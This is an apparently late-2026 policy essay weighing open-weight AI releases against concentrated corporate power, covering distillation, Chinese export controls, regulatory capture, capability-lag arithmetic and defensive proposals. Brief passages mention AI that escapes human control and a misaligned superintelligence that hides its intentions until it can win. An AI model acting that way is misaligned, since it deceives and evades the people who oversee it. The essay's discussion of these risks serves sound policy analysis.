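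It is hard to tell how much distillation contributes to a model. Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days in total, because the June order took it offline. People who spoke to Techdirt didn't see how Moonshot could have distilled K3 from it so quickly. Moonshot could still have used answers from earlier Claude models, or Fable's answers late in training. Anthropic has told a Senate committee that Alibaba ran the largest distillation operation it knows of.

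The legal case for punishing distillation is also uncertain. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition and breach of contract, and finds that none fits well. Breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, but a developer that bought a closed model's answers from someone else never agreed to the model owner's terms. The firm also notes that AI companies have themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books.

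Sanctions avoid some of these problems because the government doesn't need to win a copyright case first. They could cut a developer off from American cloud companies and customers, but could not remove what a model had already learned. A broad rule against distillation could also do harm in the United States, where startups use it too. According to PPC Land's summary, the July open-weights letter describes distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models. A narrower rule could target fake accounts and mass collection that violates a company's terms, without restricting distillation itself.

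Techdirt argues that a crackdown would add nothing to safety if governments already tested every capable model, since tests find dangerous abilities however a model acquired them. That is a good answer to fears about misuse of models that go through the tests. But Anthropic's main fear is that an authoritarian government will use distillation to make up for its lack of chips. Testing wouldn't address that, because such a government wouldn't submit its secret military models to Washington.

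### China's draft controls

China, unlike the United States, can regulate Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai before they publish. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

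This treatment is lenient, but it still requires a license, and officials could become stricter as models improve. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading President Xi's praise of openness in a July speech as a final decision. Xi also called in that speech for keeping AI secure and controllable, and Webster thinks China has not yet settled how to balance the two.

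China also has commercial reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the free models to Huawei's telecom business abroad, because Chinese companies can give away the weights and sell the products and services around them. An official in Beijing who refused a license would reduce the risk of misuse but could damage that business. The decision would also affect American users of Moonshot's models.

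Dario Amodei accepts that safety tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they threaten China too. A shared rule therefore probably has the best chance if it covers only biology. Agreeing on a rule about hacking would be harder, because the US and Chinese governments both want to be able to hack.

### The charge of regulatory capture

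David Sacks says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. He compares the proposed regulator to the state offices that license American drivers, and expects models to wait in long queues for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Techdirt adds that mandatory testing can turn into a formality that only the largest companies can afford, even if its supporters are sincere.

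Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending, or apply only to the most capable models. He also wants the same tests for open and closed models. Mishcon de Reya calls exemptions based on capability "the right structure" but says AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

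The July FRONTIER text gives an idea of who would be exempt. Its basic duties apply only to developers of frontier models that meet both of these conditions over three years, counting affiliated companies:

| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit |
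| Very large developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed outside organization |

Anthropic earned more than three times the higher revenue figure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while a university or a typical startup would be exempt. A developer that spent billions on a model, gave it away and earned under $50 million would also be exempt, however dangerous the model, so in that case the rule would favor the open developer.

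Fixed costs would burden the smallest covered companies most. If, for illustration, an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million over three years, that would be 1 percent of spending for a company just above the $1 billion threshold and 0.1 percent for one that had spent $10 billion. The difference favours the larger company but is hardly enough to drive the smaller one out. Delay could do much more harm, because a model can lose most of its lead within months.

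There is little direct evidence on what AI safety rules cost, since the federal bills haven't passed and Europe's enforcement is only months old. The Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3, which cost more than $100,000, gives a rough idea of the cost of one demanding test. That is a lot for a university but little compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

Rules can favor big companies without anyone intending it, as Europe's privacy law did. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google's and Facebook's shares grew. Most of the effect faded within the year, though it lasted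 in advertising. However, the privacy law applied to businesses of nearly every size, whereas the July FRONTIER text would exempt small developers.

A size exemption would not remove the disadvantage that open developers would face in mandatory tests, because they can't add filters to copies that other people run. This disadvantage helps Anthropic, but it reflects a real difference in risk. A fair test would also count the chance that someone steals a closed model's weights, because a stolen model has no more protection than a published one.

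In October 2026, critics accused Anthropic of proposing rules that were too weak, nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes after the backlash. The draft is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden competitors with strict rules. But a company can also benefit from a weak law that takes the place of a stronger one, so Anthropic may still have been serving its own interests.

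Krikorian finds it telling that the loudest safety warnings came when models had become cheap enough to threaten the leading labs. But his own article weakens this point, because it dates Amodei's warning to Congress about advanced open-source AI to 2023, well before Chinese open models were taking much business from competitors.

Defenders of openness also have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) presents open models as a matter of American leadership, and it also invests in companies that make and use them. The Business Software Alliance, whose members sell software to companies, cited lower costs when it urged lawmakers on December 2 to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Cheap models are good for both its members' profits and their customers.

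If Congress passes one of these bills, the charge of regulatory capture will become easier to check. The regulator could publish how long approvals take for large and small developers, how much both groups spend on compliance, and which open models it blocks and why. If it blocked open models that independent testers had found harmless, or approved closed models with known dangers, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

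## How can the two dangers be weighed against each other?

Restrictions on open weights can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it. Defenders can use the months gained to prepare, but during that time the few companies that already have the ability control it alone. A longer delay therefore reduces the danger from the ability spreading but increases the danger from concentrated corporate power.

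### The capability lag as a trade-off

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, and an open-weight model gains it L months later. Defenders start work as soon as the closed model has it, and they need D months to prepare. The time during which anyone can get the ability and defenders aren't ready is then:

*exposed period = the larger of 0 and D − L*

If the lag is six months, which is close to recent estimates for hacking, a software fix that takes two months to write and install is in place four months early, so there is no exposed period. With the same lag, a biological defense that takes 24 months, perhaps because it needs a new vaccine and factories to make it, leaves an exposed period of 18 months. Both defense times are illustrative.

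| Capability lag | Exposed period, software (D = 2) | Exposed period, biology (D = 24) | Time a few companies alone control the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 24 months | None |
| 2 months | None | 22 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | None | 18 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | None | 12 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | None | None | 24 months |

In this example, extending the lag from six months to 12 adds no protection against hacking but doubles the time that only the companies have the ability. In biology, each extra month of lag removes a month of exposure and adds a month of exclusive control.

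That exchange is worthwhile if a month of exposure to biological attack does more harm than a month of exclusive control. Suppose a month of exposure does three units of harm and a month of exclusive control does one. Total harm is then 60 units with a six-month lag and 24 units with a 24-month lag, so the longer lag is better. If exposure instead does one unit a month and exclusive control does three, the totals are 36 and 72, and publishing at once is best, at 24. In both cases, a lag longer than D only adds harm, because the defenders are already prepared. Once the defense is ready, there is therefore no longer a safety reason to withhold the model, although the developer may still have commercial reasons.

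The model leaves out a lot:

- D is much shorter for some defenders, such as Mozilla, than for others, such as a hospital.
- Criminals may misuse or steal the closed model during the lag, and defenders may not know that the ability exists.
- L and D affect each other. A small IT department may be unable to start preparing until it has an open model to work with.
- New abilities keep arriving, so defenders may have to prepare for several at once.
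- Some attacks may have no adequate defense, however long people wait.

Some software defenses also take far longer than a patch. In early December 2026, US security agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, links their appeals to recent advances in code-breaking and computer security. He warns that AI will gain other abilities nobody has planned for, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Banks, phone makers and governments will probably need years to replace their encryption, so D for this defense looks closer to the biological example than to the software one.

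### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

The lag would eventually end even if nobody published weights, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips had improved and researchers had found methods that needed less computing (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

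As the cost of a given AI ability falls, more organizations can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. They cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys for machine learning doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given result by about 72 percent a year. If the same rates applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, an equal model would cost about $28 million after one year and about $2 million after three.

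The company that spent the $100 million benefits too. If it spends the same amount a year later, it gets a model that would previously have cost about $356 million. Because of this *performance effect*, large spenders reach each new ability first and have moved on to the next one by the time smaller companies, and then individuals, can afford it. Cheaper training can produce both dangers at once, giving everyone an old hacking ability while a few companies hold a much stronger one.

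A large spender may have what Pilz and colleagues call "a full monopoly" on a new ability until others can afford it. The value of its lead then depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits were nearly perfect by the early 2000s, so better ones added little and followers could catch up. In financial trading or a court case, where one side gains by beating the other, a slightly better model can bring its user most of the rewards. Hacking a well-defended network is probably more like trading than like reading digits.

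The calculation assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that improvements reach everyone equally. Large companies have increased their spending faster than others, and they can keep their discoveries secret, so their lead may be longer than calculated. Publishing weights shortens that lead, since it gives people a model's abilities before they could afford to train such a model themselves.

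### Using the interval to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks governments should use the time before dangerous AI spreads to prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to prevent that spread by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner shares their fear of misuse but thinks such a policy would fail if it were permanent.

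Toner's argument depends on the difference between controlling the most advanced models and controlling every model with a particular ability. A government can watch the most advanced models by concentrating on a few enormous data centers, but to stop novices from attacking a power grid, it must control every model capable of helping them, and such models become cheaper each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

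She calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. Against cyberattacks, governments could use this time to help power and water companies rework their security and to put the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software. Against biological attacks, they could check DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for reducing the harm an ability causes at a given level of availability, because controlling its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows and also blocks good uses.

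Toner suggests lengthening the buffer either by delaying open releases, which extends the companies' exclusive control, or by forecasting an ability before any model has it, which does not. If defenders in the biological example had 12 months' warning before the closed model gained the ability, the exposed period would fall from 18 months to six, with the lag unchanged. Shortening D also reduces exposure without extending the companies' control. People who disagree about open weights could therefore agree on better forecasts and faster defenses.

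Forecasts can be wrong. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. A later laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit. If the alarm is false, a government that bans open models does much more harm than one that stockpiles masks, which cost little and may still be useful.

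Toner admits that her plan could fail if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models people already have much better at hacking. She also limits the plan to misuse. She is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI that escapes control, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

Governments have been slow to prepare, partly because so many people have to cooperate, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A president can restrict a few AI companies alone, and many voters would enjoy seeing those companies bear the burden. Protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes legislation, money and years of cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer protection,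 because restriction gains at most a few months and enforcing it would require licenses that permanently expand the state's power. They point out that automated tools surpassed humans at finding software flaws years ago, and that defenders benefited from free access to them. But defenders had time to learn to use those tools, whereas the open models of late 2026 can turn a flaw into a working attack within days.

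Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, would accept the slow political response and wait. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that people will refuse to pay for precautions until a first, fairly small disaster, and that governments will then act quickly. He applies this prediction to hacking and, less confidently, to biological attacks. He would not wait for a warning from a misaligned superintelligence, because it would hide its intentions until it could win. He also thinks open weights deserve a chance because they could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

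Alexander himself gives the best objection to waiting for a small disaster. Biological attacks are so rare that none might occur while AI improves from slightly helpful to extremely helpful. If attempts happened at random about once every two years, the chance of at least one in any six months would be only 22 percent. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent. At four a year, the chance would be 86 percent. Even then, a ban passed after the first attack couldn't recall the weights used in that attack. Waiting is therefore safer when the models already available can't also cause a large disaster.

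### Tiers, delays and vetted access

Several proposals try to reduce both dangers, and each gives somebody a new power.

| Proposal | Effect on lag or defense | Who decides | New power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by capability tier | Longer lag for the most dangerous models | Safety institutes and their chosen experts | To keep a model unpublished, perhaps permanently |
| Delayed release | Longer lag, for a set time or until defenses are ready | The developer or a regulator | To extend the delay |
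| Vetted access to closed models | Faster defense for selected organizations | Usually the company | To choose who gets protection and who may study the model |
| Favoring defensive technology | Faster defense for many people | Whoever pays for it | To decide what counts as defensive |

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access based on evidence of safety. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model was above a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it. Others might experiment with it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where they can use the model without getting its weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology, and perhaps with security agencies that have classified evidence.

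The thresholds could depend largely on which specialists are chosen. Özcan and colleagues compare two expert reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the research organization RAND. Both found that current AI could not carry out the whole process by itself. RAND studied general language models and was much more worried than the National Academies, which focused on specialized tools for designing proteins. Outsiders would find it even harder to challenge a threshold based on classified evidence.

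Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that models may eventually become too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them and make the companies' exclusive control permanent. Safety institutes could reduce this risk by reviewing each restricted model on a fixed date in light of new defenses. A model that was too dangerous to publish before hospitals had secured their systems might be acceptable afterward.

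Delayed release is simpler, and developers already do it informally. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A law could set a standard delay, which would leave officials little discretion, but no single length suits both a fix that takes two months and a vaccine that takes 24. If the delay instead lasted until defenses were ready, somebody would have to certify their readiness. A cautious official could wait until the slowest hospital in the country was ready, and the companies selling closed models would profit from every extra month. To limit this power, the law could end the delay automatically unless the regulator convinced a court that a particular defense needed more time.

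Like other forms of withholding, a delay works only if every capable developer observes it, and it spreads power only if developers eventually publish. A rule that requires open developers to wait but never requires closed ones to publish would, on balance, favor the closed ones.

Vetted access lets some defenders start work while the weights are still private. Pilz and colleagues recommend it for responsible researchers. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview early through one such program, Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan consider these programs important but insufficient, since schools, small businesses and local governments often lack the staff to defend themselves. Companies may also be most likely to choose organizations that would have prepared quickly without early access.

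The company running such a program can protect its partners first and leave a rival or a critic waiting. Asawa and Gonzalez observe that it also decides how much of outside evaluators' work becomes public. Özcan and colleagues suggest controlling access the way biomedical databases such as UK Biobank do, by checking researchers' credentials and holding them to security standards. If an independent body ran the checks, it could publish its criteria and hear appeals. It could still exclude people, but it would have less reason to exclude the company's competitors. It would also need to keep the weights on secure machines, since approved users can leak them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

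### Buterin's defensive program

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, puts most of his effort into shortening D. His program, d/acc (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and choosing ones that don't put a central authority in charge. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that these two aims support each other. People frightened by easy attacks accept a powerful protector, who may then stay in power, but he says they can remain independent if defense is easy.

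Buterin's examples of defense include filtering indoor air, testing wastewater for new viruses, publishing vaccine designs, and proving mathematically that software does what it should. Clean air protects people from a virus whether it came from an animal, a laboratory or a criminal with an AI model, and it does so without anyone having to control the model. Buterin criticizes people who promote decentralized AI without working on defense. He thinks they may prevent one group from ruling the world but have no answer to constant attacks.

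The program is strongest for technologies that are clearly defensive, such as air filters. Software that finds security flaws is harder to classify because it is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Funders must decide which projects count as defensive, and Buterin admits that this is difficult. *Quadratic funding*, which uses many small donations to direct a larger pot of money, can become a popularity contest, and expert panels may favor their friends. He proposes asking jurors narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a result, and letting competing AI models extend their answers to thousands of other projects. That would divide the power to choose projects, though someone would still have to select the jurors and provide the money.

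Buterin finds one criticism compelling, that the world may not have time to build these defenses if superintelligent AI is only a few years away. He would first make people legally liable for damage. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. That would give every company a reason to secure its computers, but it would be hard on a small hospital that can't afford better security.

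If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided new signatures each week. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so officials couldn't use them to punish one company or exempt their own army. This would protect against favoritism better than the arrangement in June 2026, when the US government could act against Anthropic alone. But any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign, and a hacker who disabled one might do the same, by accident or on purpose.

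EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (December 2026) describes a new essay in which Buterin applies his argument to the leading labs. He objects to "Plan C", under which safety-minded labs would gain a lead, push for a worldwide halt, and share the benefits later. He argues that if several labs tried this, each would see the others as a threat and they would race. Buterin suggests dividing a model's weights among machines in different countries so that no single organization has them all. Each country might then be able to block the model's use. This would check a company or government seeking sole control, but it could also cause deadlock in an emergency.

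Buterin also sympathizes with open-weight developers. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that he wants public access to models alongside distributed defenses and cross-border oversight. If governments published the models now and built the defenses later, they would create the period of exposure his program is meant to avoid. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues likewise made society's ability to withstand attacks a separate research priority in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

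### The questions that should decide a reader's answer

The same reader can reasonably favor release for one ability and restraint for another, because the facts differ between hacking, biology and misalignment.

| Question of fact | Answer that favors release | Answer that favors restraint |
|---|---|---|
| How long do the main defenses take? | Less than the capability lag | Much longer than the lag |
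| Does withholding weights keep the ability from attackers? | No, because others publish it or thieves steal it | Yes, because nearly every capable developer withholds it |
| Can small organizations defend themselves without their own copy? | No, because vetted programs leave them out | Yes, through suppliers or a public service |
| Would a small disaster come before a large one? | Yes, and there would be time to respond | No, or the weights would already be everywhere |
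| Do published weights weaken the leading companies and governments? | Yes, because an adequate model is enough for most purposes | No, because better models and more compute decide the outcome |
| How far does the harm from a misaligned model spread? | Mostly to its own users | To people who never used it |
| Can developers remove a dangerous ability so that it stays removed? | Yes, at little cost to the model's other uses | No, or only by ruining the model |

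Better evidence could settle these questions, at least in principle. It could not settle the following questions of value:

- Is a month under the control of a few companies worse than a month of exposure to attack? People who think so should favor release even when defenses are slow.
- Who has to prove their case when the evidence is missing? Release is the default if the burden falls on those who would restrict a model, and restraint is the default if it falls on those who would publish it.
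- How much extra weight should a small chance of mass death receive? The more weight it gets, the stronger the case for restraint in biology. Someone who gives similar weight to a small chance of permanent tyranny has a reason to favor release, provided that open weights would actually make tyranny less likely.
- Do people in countries without leading AI companies have a right to run the technology themselves? If they do, a restriction that American or Chinese officials impose on them needs a much stronger justification. If they are mainly owed protection from its dangers, restraint is easier to defend.
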